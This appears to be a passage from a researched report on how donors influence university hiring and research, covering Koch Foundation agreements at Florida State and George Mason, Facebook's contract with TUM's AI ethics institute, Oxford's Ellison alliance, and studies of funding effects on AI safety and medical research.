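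The foundation defended the terms as a way to ensure its gifts were used as it intended. Ryan Stowers, who directed its higher education programs, told Inside Higher Ed that universities often alter or ignore donors' intentions, and that a charitable foundation has a legal duty to spend money on its mission. He said the foundation therefore made most of its gifts for short periods. Short periods keep a gift close to its purpose, but they also mean the university has to ask for more money sooner.

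Barron asked the Faculty Senate to examine the deal. A committee of five read the agreement and internal emails, and heard from about half of the economics faculty. The review came out in July 2011, and Rockwell (2011) summarized it in *FSU faculty approves Koch deal, with caveats* as finding that the university had done nothing wrong. Barron acknowledged that the agreement's wording left room for more influence than anyone had intended. Two months later, the Senate's steering committee reported that the review had eased concerns about academic freedom (FSU Faculty Senate, *Faculty Senate Minutes*, 2011).

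The early draft of the review was much harsher. Jayne Standley, the committee's co-chair, wrote it, and the FSU Progress Coalition and UnKoch My Campus published it in full in 2015. In it, the committee said the agreement allowed "undue, outside influence" and advised the university to consider ending it. Dissenting economists had reported an atmosphere of intimidation, and the dean had refused their request for a vote because, as he told the committee, he did not intend to take their input. According to the campaigners, the final version dropped the passages on intimidation and recommended only a partial suspension until the parties revised the terms.

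In a 2014 email quoted in the dossier, Standley wrote that her co-chair, Eric Walker, had "softened the wording" but changed none of the recommendations, though she was unsure which version she had. The dossier reports that Walker said he and Barron, the university's president, had edited the final text. If so, Barron helped edit a review of his own university's conduct. The draft is one co-chair's version, so it is weaker evidence of the committee's view than the final text, but it is still good evidence of what economists in the department had told the committee.

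### What changed in 2013

Florida State and the foundation signed a revised agreement in February 2013, and Academe Blog later published the text. The new agreement kept the objectives and the foundation's promise of $1.5 million but changed the order of the hiring steps.

| Term | 2008 agreement | 2013 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory board | Three members chosen by the foundation in consultation with the department chair | Two economics professors and one foundation representative |
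| Shortlist for a professorship | Board judged which candidates qualified for funding | Board could discuss candidates but not approve or reject them |
| Finalist | No money without the board's approval | Department made its offer first; the foundation then decided whether to pay |
| Professors' annual review | Had to cover how well they advanced the objectives | Ordinary department rules only |
| Teaching post without tenure | Renewal each year required a satisfactory evaluation by the department and the board | The same |

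The agreement is ambiguous about who picked the two professors on the board. It could mean that the foundation chose only its own representative or that it chose all three members, as the campaigners assume. The board still had to be unanimous "in all matters", but this gave the foundation no veto over professorships, because the board no longer made any decision about them that a single member could block. The rule had more effect on the teaching post, whose holder needed a satisfactory evaluation from the board every year. The foundation's representative alone could therefore stop the renewal.

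The foundation could no longer stop the university from hiring a professor. The agreement stated that the foundation's funding decision would "under no circumstances jeopardize the offer". The foundation could still refuse to pay, as any funder can, and whether that amounts to a veto depends on the dean's budget. Suppose the department's first choice is a labor economist whom the foundation might not fund, and its second is a specialist in property rights whom the foundation certainly would. A dean with money to spare can take the risk and hire the labor economist. Otherwise, the dean cannot approve an offer that the university may have to pay for alone, so the department will be tempted to choose the property specialist, and no record will show that the foundation objected to anyone. Claudine Gay's "quiet veto", in which administrators act on an objection that a donor has not made, would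 work this way.

A later Florida State president said in a statement that the dean and department decided on each hire according to whether the university could support the post itself, and only afterwards applied to the foundation. The Faculty Senate's steering committee also concluded that the 2013 agreement did not restrict academic freedom. The campaigners point to a 2008 attachment in which the parties agreed that Florida State would not have created the posts without the donor's money. Both accounts could be true at different dates. But if the university could pay for every post without the foundation, it is hard to see why it accepted the foundation's conditions.

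In the 2013 text, the university also promised to recruit people who supported the objectives, so part of the board's earlier screening moved into the university's own searches. The foundation could revoke the agreement if the university broke its terms, or if the foundation reasonably judged that revoking it was necessary to protect its charitable purposes. If the foundation withdrew to protect the objectives, it still had to pay for posts it had already approved in writing, but the agreement did not require this when it withdrew on other grounds.

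Mark Isaac, the chair of the economics department, said that forbidding his colleagues to apply to a foundation because other people disliked it would be a "gross violation of academic freedom." He had a point, since choosing whom to ask for money is part of choosing what to study. But he was defending the right to apply for grants, and critics of the agreement objected to its conditions. The faculty leaders and other critics whom Inside Higher Ed interviewed in 2011 said that Koch's politics were irrelevant to their complaint.

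*A Case Study in Academic Crime* (2017), by the campaign group UnKoch My Campus, reported that administrators had quietly let the agreement end in 2015. Most of its programs and professorships moved to the university's new L. Charles Hilton Jr. Center, and the foundation gave the center $539,000 in 2016.

### The George Mason agreements

George Mason received far more Koch money than any other university. By 2011 Koch had given it more than $30 million over 20 years, according to Hundley, while most colleges on the foundation's list got a few thousand dollars. Students there tried for years to see the contracts. According to the campaigners' dossier, the university denied one records request, another would have cost thousands of dollars, and administrators had blocked a similar effort by the Faculty Senate.

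In 2018 George Mason released agreements it had made with the Koch Foundation and other donors between 2003 and 2011. FIRE's *Open records request reveals donor influence at George Mason University* describes them as giving donors broad input into faculty employment. FIRE is a free speech organisation that also defends conservative speakers, so it had no obvious reason to exaggerate. Under some agreements, donors named two of the five members of the committee that selected a professor. Others set up advisory boards that assessed the professors' performance and could recommend removing them. The university's president, Ángel Cabrera, admitted that the terms fell short of the academic independence he expected in a gift.

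On paper, the George Mason donors had less power over hiring than the foundation had at Florida State in 2008. If a selection committee decides by majority, two members cannot outvote the other three, while one member of a board that must be unanimous can block any decision. But a committee member still reads the applications, argues over the shortlist and knows who was rejected. The George Mason terms also let a donor-backed board recommend that a professor lose the post, whereas the 2008 Florida State agreement only added the donor's objectives to a professor's ordinary review. Such a recommendation does not bind a university, but a department that hopes to renew the gift has a reason to take it seriously.

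After the release, an internal committee reviewed hundreds of George Mason's gift agreements. It reported nothing "egregious", according to UnKoch My Campus' *A Closer Look at GMU's Review of Gift Agreements* (2018). The campaign group still saw the findings as proof of a widespread pattern of donor influence. It also complained that the committee had left out centers such as Mercatus, a free-market research center on campus with Charles Koch on its board.

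A student group called Transparent GMU had meanwhile sued for more gift records, which were held by George Mason's foundation. Many American public universities raise money through a separate private foundation like this one. The students argued that the foundation did the university's work and so came under Virginia's open records law. They lost at trial, and in 2019 the Supreme Court of Virginia also ruled against them because the foundation was not a public body. The agreements released in 2018 came from a separate request. The ruling meant that a public university in Virginia could in practice keep a gift agreement private if its foundation held the only copy.

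### Later Koch contracts

Other universities accepted terms similar to Florida State's around the same time. *Koch Oversteps of Academic Freedom* quotes agreements with Utah State University from 2008, and with Clemson University and West Virginia University from 2009. Each let the foundation stop paying if the professors it supported did not advance the stated objectives. At Clemson and West Virginia, the foundation could do so with 15 days' notice, as at Florida State, and could also demand the return of unspent money.

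Some later contracts gave universities more time and used more careful wording. Under a 2015 agreement for a center at the University of Louisville, a dissatisfied donor had to try to meet the university within 60 days and then give 30 days' notice before leaving, which is six times as long in total as at Florida State. The university had to keep supporting the tenure-track posts indefinitely even if the donor left. A 2016 agreement with Ball State University presented the institute's mission as the university's own, and the donor merely relied on the university's description of it. With this wording the university can more easily say that it sets its own direction, though the mission still concerns the "virtues of free enterprise".

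The foundation's 2016 grants to Florida State went to people with less permanent jobs. AlterNet reported more than $800,000 over five years, including money for a postdoctoral fellow, three PhD students and psychologists' research on moral beliefs about freedom and inequality. Fixed-term funding like this does not commit the university to paying a professor for decades.

### Did the money change what people taught or concluded?

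The best evidence about the two professors hired in 2009 favors the university. In the harsh draft of the 2011 review, Standley recorded that the economics faculty unanimously considered them outstanding scholars. Their colleagues said that the two had no limits on their research or teaching, and that nobody feared outside influence would bias their work. The committee wanted to end the agreement, so it had little reason to invent this. In the Independent Institute's *Philanthropy and Academic Freedom at Florida State University*, a department economist also said that nobody in the department objected to the hires, though he conceded that he might be too close to the matter to judge. But the professors had been there for only about two years, and colleagues are not neutral judges of their own department's hiring.

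A selection effect would also explain the absence of pressure, since the board had screened the candidates beforehand. Benson told Hundley that six of his 30 staff, including himself, belonged to the free-market camp, and that he agreed with the foundation "whether they give us money or not". Measuring the money's effect on the department's research would require comparing the two professors with the people the department would have hired without the board, or comparing the same scholars' work before and after the gift. The Faculty Senate's committee instead interviewed people and read documents, which can uncover threats and conflicts of interest but not a gradual change in a department's conclusions.

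The evidence about students is stronger. In 2014 a university committee reported that graduate students on Koch fellowships were told they would move to an ordinary teaching assistantship if their research interests changed. The campaigners calculated that this meant half the pay for 20 or more hours of work a week instead of 10. The rule concerned topics, not findings, and any fellowship tied to a subject penalises students who leave it. But a student who would lose half her pay by changing subject is less free to choose one than a classmate without a fellowship.

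The money also affected undergraduate teaching. According to Standley's draft, untenured lecturers paid with Koch money taught introductory courses to about 7,000 students a year, and critics in the department said that control of those courses had passed from the whole faculty to the donor's program. The later president denied that donors had any control over the curriculum and said that faculty committees decided on all courses. Standley's account dates from 2011 and the president's from after the 2013 revision, so control of the courses may have changed in between.

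At George Mason, the clearest sign of an effect is political. Hundley reported that scholars at the Mercatus Center had been the first to suggest eliminating 14 of the 23 regulations that President George W. Bush said he wanted to eliminate. This shows that the center's work reached the White House, but the scholars may have held those views before Koch gave any money.

Better evidence of conclusions fixed in advance comes from Suffolk University in Boston, where the Beacon Hill Institute had received more than $800,000 from the Koch Foundation since 2008. In a grant proposal that became public in 2013, the institute promised research that would help to "weaken or destroy" a regional program to limit greenhouse gases, and it measured success partly by changes in the law. Suffolk said it would not have authorised the proposal, and in 2015 it announced it would cut ties with the institute.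 The dossier's account of the case does not identify the Koch Foundation as the proposal's recipient. Nobody has produced a similar document about the professors at Florida State.

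## Have donors had a say in who is hired at AI centers?

Facebook's agreement with the Technical University of Munich (TUM) is the clearest reported case of a funder having a written say over a post at an AI center. In January 2019 the company promised TUM $7.5 million over five years for a new Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence. The contract named the institute's director, and the university could replace him only with Facebook's written approval. No similar clause has come to light at the AI safety and ethics centers that rely on foundations or rich individuals. Those donors' known influence on hiring is looser and comes mainly from choosing which leader to fund.

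### Facebook's contract in Munich

In its announcement, Facebook (2019) called the institute's work independent and wrote that AI posed complex problems "which industry alone cannot answer". The director was Christoph Lütge, a professor of business ethics who had worked at TUM since 2010, in an endowed chair named after the Siemens executive Peter Löscher.

The university and Facebook kept their contract confidential, but parts of it reached the German press. Besides its say over the director, Facebook had the right to stop paying at any time after the first instalment. The size of the instalments is not known, but if there were five equal ones, Facebook could have withheld $6 million of the $7.5 million.

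TUM had made Lütge a professor nine years before Facebook funded the institute. The reported clause gives Facebook a say only if the university wants to replace him, and it doesn't let Facebook propose a successor. If the faculty had wanted to hand the institute to a sharp critic of social media in the third year, Facebook could have refused, leaving the university to keep Lütge or break the contract. Facebook could also have agreed and then stopped paying. The Koch Foundation's 2008 agreement with Florida State went further, because a donor-appointed board screened the candidates for every professorship the gift was to fund.

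A funder's veto can also matter in disputes that don't involve the funder. In 2021 the Bavarian cabinet dismissed Lütge from the state's ethics council after he publicly criticised COVID lockdowns. If the university had also wanted to replace him as the institute's director, it would have needed Facebook's approval.

A company that pays for research often wants a clause like this in case the lead researcher leaves, because it chose the project partly for that person's skills. But the University of California treats a funder's right to approve key personnel as a sign that the money is a sponsored award, not a gift. TUM called Facebook's money a "financial gift", and Lütge said in DWIH New York's *An Interview with Christoph Lütge* that there were "no obligations whatsoever towards Facebook". California's rules do not apply in Munich, but by their standard the clause counts against both descriptions.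 The clause also covered the head of a whole institute whose subject included the ethics of Facebook's own products.

### The university's answer

TUM told its critics that Facebook had no influence. In January 2019, Verena Osgyan, a Green member of the Bavarian state parliament, asked the state government how the university would protect the institute's independence. The science ministry replied that Facebook had set no requirements and that the institute was fully independent in its research priorities, teaching and future partnerships (Bayerischer Landtag, *Anfragen zum Plenum zur Plenarsitzung am 23. Januar 2019*, 2019).

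In July Osgyan asked for the wording of the contract. The ministry answered, in the Bayerischer Landtag's *Anfragen zum Plenum zur Plenarsitzung am 16./17./18. Juli 2019* (2019), that it did not have the exact text. It repeated its assurance and gave as its source the university, which was a party to the contract. The Deutscher Bundestag's *Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence an der TU München* (2019) reproduces a reply to the Left party in which the federal government wrote that it had no details of the agreement and that protecting academic freedom was the university's job.

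When the institute opened that October, AIwire's *TUM Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence Officially Opened* (2019) again described the donation as free of conditions. That is hard to reconcile with a contract that fixed the director. The ministry's narrower claim is easier to defend, because the ministry asked whether a funder could influence the content of research and did not list the choice of director among the areas in which the institute was independent. The institute's researchers could have had full academic freedom while the university lacked full control over who led them.

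Lütge made a similar case in Times Higher Education's *Facebook-funded AI ethics institute faces independence questions* (2019). He had "clear statements" in writing that the institute could spend the money on any research it liked, and said he would not have accepted it otherwise. No Facebook employee would sit on the advisory board. He added that the money would pay for temporary doctoral and postdoctoral researchers rather than permanent professorships, so the institute would be under less pressure to win a second grant and could risk antagonising Facebook.

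His last point holds for the university, which took on no lifelong salaries. His own chair did not depend on Facebook either, and the institute belonged to a larger center that already had 58 research staff and four professors. The junior researchers were at greater risk, because a missed instalment could end their jobs.

Lütge also told Times Higher Education that he saw nothing wrong with a company funding research to improve its reputation if the research helped many people, but he warned that Facebook could not just hand over the money and ignore the findings. Christian Kreiss, a professor at Aalen University of Applied Sciences, accused TUM of becoming an extension of Facebook's marketing. Lütge may well have held his view long before he dealt with Facebook, but the clause still made it harder for the university to replace him with someone more suspicious of company money.

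Facebook had more at stake than most donors, since it faced the threat of regulation and the institute was to develop guidelines for lawmakers. Its contract is therefore poor evidence of how often foundations ask for a veto, but it shows that a veto can be short and can easily appear alongside a promise of free research. There is no public report that Facebook ever used the veto.

### Funding a leader and joining a search

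A donor can influence appointments without a clause giving it a say in hiring by funding a center because of the person who runs it, as Open Philanthropy did with Stuart Russell at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley. The director then recruits most of the staff, so in a small center the donor's choice of whom to fund affects nearly every later appointment.

A funder may influence the choice of that director's successor even if it has no right to object. Suppose a center has a five-year grant of $2 million a year and its director leaves in year four. The university can appoint anyone, but a year later the funder will decide whether to renew the grant, and it will be judging the successor. A search committee that knows this will wonder what the funder thinks of each finalist, and one of its members may phone and ask. In Munich, Facebook could have blocked the appointment,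 whereas here the funder's opinion counts only if the committee lets it. With $10 million at stake, the committee has a strong reason to do so.

Donors can also influence hiring through outside members of search committees, as some of the George Mason agreements allowed. Outside members are often useful, particularly in a new subject where nobody on campus can judge the candidates' work, but it matters who picks them. In AI safety, having the university pick them may not be enough to prevent donor influence. A few funders pay for so much of the research that the university could independently choose an expert whose salary comes from the center's donor.

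### Joint posts at Oxford and the Ellison Institute

In a joint post, a scientist works for both a university and an outside organisation. Oxford adopted joint posts on a large scale in December 2024, when it formed an alliance with the Ellison Institute of Technology. Larry Ellison, co-founder of the software company Oracle, set up the institute and is building it a campus on the edge of the city. The University of Oxford (2024) reported that the institute was investing at least £100 million in joint research and £30 million in scholarships for at least 100 doctoral students in the fundamentals of AI.

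The alliance is a good example of joint appointments. Under what the partners call the "Alliance Faculty" model, Oxford academics can work at the institute, and some of the scientists whom the institute recruits take up academic appointments at Oxford. However, the alliance is not a center for AI safety or ethics, and the money is not a plain gift. *Larry Ellison scales back £10 billion Oxford science initiative*, a late 2025 article in Oxford's student newspaper, Cherwell, reports that the university can get back up to 120% of the funding where the institute alone holds the intellectual property.

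This reverses the order that Florida State adopted in 2013, when the department made its offer and the Koch Foundation then decided whether to pay. Here the institute recruits a scientist by its own standards, and the university then gives her an academic position. Oxford did not say in its announcement who decides on the academic position. If a faculty panel assesses each scientist and can turn her down, the university keeps control of its appointments, although it chooses from a pool the institute has assembled. If the appointment is more or less automatic, the institute is in effect choosing Oxford academics.

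Even a careful panel would find it awkward to refuse a scientist who is already in the city, may be eminent, and may be getting most of her salary from the Ellison Institute. Medical schools have shared staff with hospitals for generations, and few people think that hospitals run the faculty. But a hospital has a settled purpose and many people in charge, while the institute's direction depends heavily on one man.

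The institute's president, John Bell, who had been Oxford's Regius Professor of Medicine until 2024, left in September 2025. Cherwell's *Larry Ellison Institute gives Oxford £118 million for AI vaccine research* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Bell had clashed with Ellison over staffing, including Ellison's decisions to fire senior people without involving him. The report concerns the institute's own staff, not Oxford posts, but anyone with a joint post would depend on the same management for half of their job.

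Cherwell reported that more than a dozen people involved described how Ellison had tightened his control and cut the institute's 10 to 20 projects to a handful. One former employee called it "a bait and switch". In December 2024, one of the alliance's four research themes was government innovation in the age of AI. By October 2025, AI and robotics had replaced it at the institute, according to Times Higher Education's *Ellison invests a further £890 million in Oxford science campus* (2025). Some of the staff working on AI in government moved to the Tony Blair Institute, which Ellison also funds. An academic who had taken a joint post to study how governments use AI could have found within ten months that the institute was no longer interested in her subject, without any decision by Oxford.

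Ellison's institute has scaled back its research plans but not its building plans. Only £2 billion of the £10 billion that Ellison had projected over a decade was committed, according to Cherwell, and people close to the institute warned that the total was not guaranteed. But in October 2025 he agreed to add £890 million to the original £1 billion for the campus and to expand it from 300,000 to 2 million square feet. It would have room for up to 7,000 employees, while Cherwell puts Oxford's research staff at 5,000. If one in 20 of those employees took an Oxford appointment, that would be 350 people, equal to 7% of the university's present research staff. With that many joint posts, the rules for approving them would matter much more than they do for a few star scientists.

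Oxford defended the alliance, saying that it "continues with real momentum" and was expanding its existing expertise. Although the institute's own plans had shrunk, its funding for Oxford had held up. It was still paying the university £20 million a year, which would add up to the promised £100 million in five years, and had promised another £118 million for vaccine research that uses AI. Oxford's defense does not address appointments, but nobody has reported that Ellison chose or blocked an Oxford academic.

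### Oxford's and Cambridge's ethics and risk centers

Much less is known about hiring at the centers closer to AI safety. Oxford's announcement of Stephen Schwarzman's gift, which paid for the building that houses its Institute for Ethics in AI, did not describe his rights under the agreement. The Leverhulme Trust chose Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence through a competition and paid for postdoctoral posts, but this does not show how the center filled them. Jaan Tallinn co-founded Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and was its first donor. A co-founder's opinion of a candidate may influence hiring even without a contractual right, though there is no evidence that Tallinn used his position this way.

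Missing hiring terms in a gift announcement are not a sign that the donor controls hiring. Suppose that universities leave these terms out of 95% of announcements, whether or not the donor has a veto. A reader who thought there was a 10% chance of a veto before reading such an announcement should still think so afterwards. Universities have ordinary reasons for omitting the terms, such as protecting a donor's privacy or treating announcements as publicity. Missing terms don't show that the donor lacks control, either. In the Munich case, the university denied that any conditions existed, but the contract reportedly contained one.

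### How the evidence compares with a written veto

No AI safety center is known to have given a donor a written veto over appointments, and no donor is known to have rejected a candidate at one. The evidence against the Koch Foundation was much stronger, because Florida State's contract is public and the university's president confirmed how heavily the advisory board had cut the list of candidates. For AI safety, the strongest evidence is Open Philanthropy's own account of why it wanted to fund Russell. It shows a donor choosing a leader but leaving later appointments to him and the university.

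The absence of a known donor veto is stronger evidence if people have looked hard for one. Students and campaigners spent years investigating the Koch agreements and used open records laws to get them. AI safety gifts do not seem to have received as much scrutiny. People can request records from Berkeley under California's public records law and from Oxford and Cambridge under the UK's Freedom of Information Act, though there are exemptions for confidential and commercially sensitive material. MIT is private and has no similar duty to disclose records.

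There is also reason to expect few vetoes at AI centers, because a donor who has already chosen a like-minded director has much less need to check each appointment. The Koch Foundation, by contrast, was paying for posts in an ordinary economics department, where many applicants would not have shared its views.

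## Does donor money change what researchers study and what they find?

Money can change which topics researchers work on, who becomes a researcher, and what researchers conclude. The evidence for each effect is different, though critics of donors often treat them as one claim. Money does change what researchers study, but it takes a lot of money to get established scientists to switch topics. It also seems to bring new people into a subject, and donors have spent much of their AI safety money this way. The best evidence that money changes conclusions comes from companies that fund research on their own products, and only part of that evidence applies to foundations.

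### Topics

In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), the economist Kyle Myers estimated how much money it takes to draw scientists away from their usual work. He used their responses to grants that the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of medical research in the United States, sometimes offers for topics it has picked. According to the abstract of an earlier draft, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), a funder must offer four times as much money, or an extra $1 million a year, to shift a scientist's direction by one standard deviation, which Myers calls a qualitatively small difference.

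Open Philanthropy's founding grant to CHAI at Berkeley averaged $1.1 million a year. By Myers's estimate, that would have been enough to get one medical scientist to change research direction slightly, and CHAI started with eight professors. If computer scientists are even roughly as hard to redirect, the grant was too small to change the direction of all eight. More likely, it funded more of the work they already wanted to do.

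Getting researchers to change topics probably takes less money in AI than in medicine, where a laboratory may own equipment and employ staff that suit only one problem. It takes even less for a first-year doctoral student, who has no established direction to give up. Myers also found that targeted grants may be worth their extra cost because more productive scientists pursue them.

A funder can avoid most of this cost by choosing among topics that scientists already study. The tobacco industry did this for decades through its Council for Tobacco Research. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) reports that the people who controlled the money, usually lawyers, refused any proposal that acknowledged that nicotine is addictive or smoking dangerous. They instead funded basic cancer science and research on other possible causes of lung cancer, such as keeping pet birds. By 1986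 the council claimed $130 million in grants and nearly 2,600 papers, many of them sound. The council's motives became public only through litigation in the 1990s.

Social media research may show a similar tilt. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 papers from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. In 49% of them, at least one author had recently worked for, collaborated with or received money from Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. The researchers sorted the papers into five topics, and in three of them about half the papers had such ties, as expected if ties were unrelated to topic. But ties were more common than expected in research on why people share misinformation, and rare in research on how the platforms themselves work. That pattern would suit a company that prefers to discuss its users rather than its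 product. Bak-Coleman and colleagues could not tell whether the companies had changed what scientists studied or had supported scientists who already studied it.

The amount a donor gives to a field shows what the donor wants scholars to study, but not whether anyone stopped studying something else or whether the research would have happened without the money. Critics of AI safety funding often rely on such totals. For example, a position paper from AlgorithmWatch, a group that campaigns on the social effects of algorithms, cites $336 million that Open Philanthropy directed to AI safety research as a sign that fear of superintelligence decides where resources go.

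*A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, comes closer to testing the influence of foundation money. It lists 323 events in the history of AI safety from 2005 to June 2026, including grants, and compares them with the number of papers on each topic. If donors set the agenda, papers should follow grants. Something like this happened in AI governance, where grants rose from $0.4 million in 2018 to $18.4 million in 2023, ahead of publications. But papers on interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI model, rose from about 34 in 2020 to 657 in 2025, even though the field received only about $1 million in grants of its own.

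These figures are rough. AI companies do a good deal of interpretability research with their own money, and a general grant to a university center may pay for some without being labeled as interpretability funding. The author also warns that the number of events partly reflects search effort. At least one entry is wrong, listing CHAI's five-year founding grant as a two-year grant. Still, the interpretability figures make it hard to believe that grants alone decide what AI safety researchers study.

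### People

Donors have spent heavily on bringing people into AI safety. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* lists roughly $764 million in individual grants, of which $326 million (43%) went to field-building, such as fellowships and funds that make smaller grants. That category includes some large government programs.

Shazeda Ahmed, a social scientist then at Princeton, and her colleagues studied how this recruitment works by examining web forums, career advice, AI forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. Their paper, *Field Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), argues that people interested in effective altruism, existential risk and the long-term future have merged into one "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of deciding what is true. As an example, they describe an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group and reads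 *Superintelligence*, by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. She then takes a job building language models to make them safer, and reads research on the community's forums in her spare time. By then, although nobody has told her what to think, most of what she reads and many of the people she trusts come from the same community.

The FTX Future Fund, which drew on Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency fortune, gave at least $18.7 million to AI safety between February and August 2022. Ahmed and colleagues write that its grants strengthened and expanded the AI safety community, which was "still going strong" after the fund collapsed that November. Donor money may therefore have a lasting effect on who works in a subject, although other donors were still funding the field and some people would have stayed without them.

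The early donors also helped to decide whose ideas newcomers would learn. According to Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, a small group of private donors paid for the first work on extreme risks from AI. Staff at two organisations, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, wrote most of the influential early articles. Researchers still use terms those organisations promoted, such as "alignment". Campos and Schiff report the criticism that AI safety is a "near-monoculture", and attribute this partly to habits of thought that developed around the California institute. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* similarly argues that researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem and may have lost some of academia's strengths along with its drawbacks.

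Ahmed and colleagues describe a community but have no comparison group, so they cannot show who would have entered AI safety without donors. A better test would compare applicants who narrowly won a fellowship with those who narrowly missed one, counting how many in each group were still working in the field five years later.

Researchers in neighbouring subjects notice the money in AI safety. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 93 people who work on AI safety or ethics and interviewed 17 of them, one of whom said that "the safety groups have money and presence". But the survey found no clear gap in funding. It asked how much a lack of money had held back studies with human participants, on a scale from 0 to 4. Technical researchers averaged 2.1, those who study AI's social side 2.2, and governance researchers 2.6, and these differences were not statistically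 significant. This is weak evidence that donors treat the groups equally, because the question covered only one kind of research and most respondents came through one conference.

Bo and colleagues also found that cost can affect the choice of method. One interviewee lost a grant and could not run a planned $300,000 study of how people interact with AI. Another estimated that a purely computational paper costs less than $1,000. When money is short, researchers have a reason to choose the cheaper method, whatever the donor prefers.

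### Conclusions

Medicine has the best evidence that funders affect findings, because most reports of clinical trials name the funder and many trials are similar enough to compare. In 2017, Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence, published an analysis combining 75 studies of company funding. Those studies compared more than 8,000 trials in total, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. The analysis found that trials paid for by drug companies tend to favor those companies, according to Bosten and Kleinberg (2025) in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*.

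*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* (Siena et al., 2023) examined 409 prominent trials that had company money. Of the 303 trials that companies paid for entirely, 279 (92%) favored the sponsor's treatment, compared with 85 of the 106 (80%) where companies shared the cost with others. These figures do not show how often wholly independent trials favor a treatment. Bias may not explain the whole gap, since a company may pay for a trial alone only when it is confident that its drug works.

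Sometimes a sponsor affects how researchers describe a result more than the result itself. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* covers animal studies of statins, which lower cholesterol. The studies without company money measured larger benefits. Yet the conclusions favored the drug in 18 of the 19 company-sponsored studies (95%), compared with 21 of the 28 others (75%). With so few studies, the gap in conclusions could be due to chance.

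Unlike a foundation, a drug company needs a particular result from the trials it funds, because that result helps to sell the drug. Donors to most technical research on AI safety have no such preferred result. For example, a donor who pays for a method of detecting deception in AI models presumably wants to know if the method fails. But some foundations have built their programs on a belief, such as that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. For them, research that estimates the probability of a catastrophe is the closest equivalent to a drug trial, because a very low estimate would undermine the case for the whole program.

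Open Philanthropy has paid people to challenge its own beliefs about AI. In March 2023 it launched a contest for essays that might change its views on when transformative AI will arrive and how dangerous it will be. Schukraft (2023), announcing the results, reported 135 entries and prizes of $25,000 to $50,000. Open Philanthropy also gave $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute as part of its continued interest in challenges to its worldview. A donor who only wanted agreement would have had little reason to do this. However, Open Philanthropy judged the entries itself, and the prizes were too small to cover five years of a researcher's salary.

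Foundations may also influence conclusions through gratitude, even if they have no product to sell. *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research* (2020) reports that small gifts affect doctors' decisions more than doctors assume. Even small favors make people want to give something back. A scholar whose center exists because of one family's money might hesitate to dismiss that family's main worry, and she might not notice that she is hesitating.

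Studies of sponsorship rarely look for bias from foundation funding, because researchers tend to count foundations among the unbiased funders. *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias, Study Sponsorship*, for example, covers reviews of whether artificially sweetened drinks affect weight. Three of the four reviews sponsored by the sweetener industry had results in its favor, compared with one of the ten sponsored by governments and private non-profits. These numbers are tiny, but the bigger problem is that the design would treat any bias the non-profits had as part of the neutral baseline.

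### The Grey Hoodie study

The best-known numbers on AI ethics and company money come from a study by Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla, named after Project Whitecoat, a tobacco company's secret effort to recruit friendly scientists. They searched websites and CVs for awards or grants that research professors in computer science at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto had received from 14 technology companies at any point in their careers. They counted professors as working on AI ethics if they had published at least one paper on ethics or fairness between January 2015 and April 2020.

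| Group | Professors | Known funding history | Funded by a listed company | Share of those known | Share of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 267 | 149 | 77 | 52% | 29% |
| AI | 135 | 83 | 48 | 58% | 36% |
| AI ethics | 49 | 33 | 19 | 58% | 39% |

The commonly quoted figure that 58% of AI ethics professors had company money is based on 19 of 33 professors. The Abdallas could not find enough information on another 16, so the true share among all 49 could be from 39% to 71%.

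The share for AI professors in general is also 58%, so professors who wrote about ethics were no more likely to have had company money than other AI professors. This suggests that companies were funding AI research, not seeking out its critics. Abdalla and Abdalla included the AI group because they recognised that company funding of AI research in general was a possible confounder. Their wider measure, which also counted graduate funding and past jobs, including internships, covered 32 of 33 ethics professors (97%) and 75 of 85 AI professors (88%). The 88% figure may be unreliable because the AI table repeats the ethics table's rows for Stanford and Berkeley, and its rows do not add up to its total.

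The strongest objection to the Abdallas' study is that it counts which professors received company money but does not check whether they reached different conclusions from unfunded ones. A professor who won a Google fellowship in 2006 and attacked Google in a 2019 paper would count as funded. The Abdallas wrote that they could not prove that companies intended to influence academia, but argued that the money distorts research even without intent. Mohamed Abdalla and other colleagues later wrote *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?* (Aitken et al., 2023), a study of how much language researchers rely on companies' models and data. They state that their work "is not proof of industry capture", and explain that capture is very hard to prove without evidence of intent or a way to know what researchers would have done otherwise.

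The Grey Hoodie data are more than six years old. In a later, much larger study, Bosten and Kleinberg examined 58,687 papers on language processing from 2000 to 2024 and found that 27.65% had at least one author with a company affiliation. The share was above a third in 2024. Bosten and Kleinberg define every such paper as having a conflict of interest but do not claim that the conflict did harm.

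*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, Ruas and two colleagues, 2025) examined the funders of about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences. Between 2018 and 2022, large technology companies funded 10% of the papers, while public or non-profit bodies funded 51%. The 10% is far below the 58% figure because it counts only the money behind a particular paper, while the 58% counts every award in a professor's career. The 10% is also a minimum, since it depends mostly on what authors acknowledged. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found that 49% of social media papers had a company tie, but only 20% disclosed one that readers could identify.

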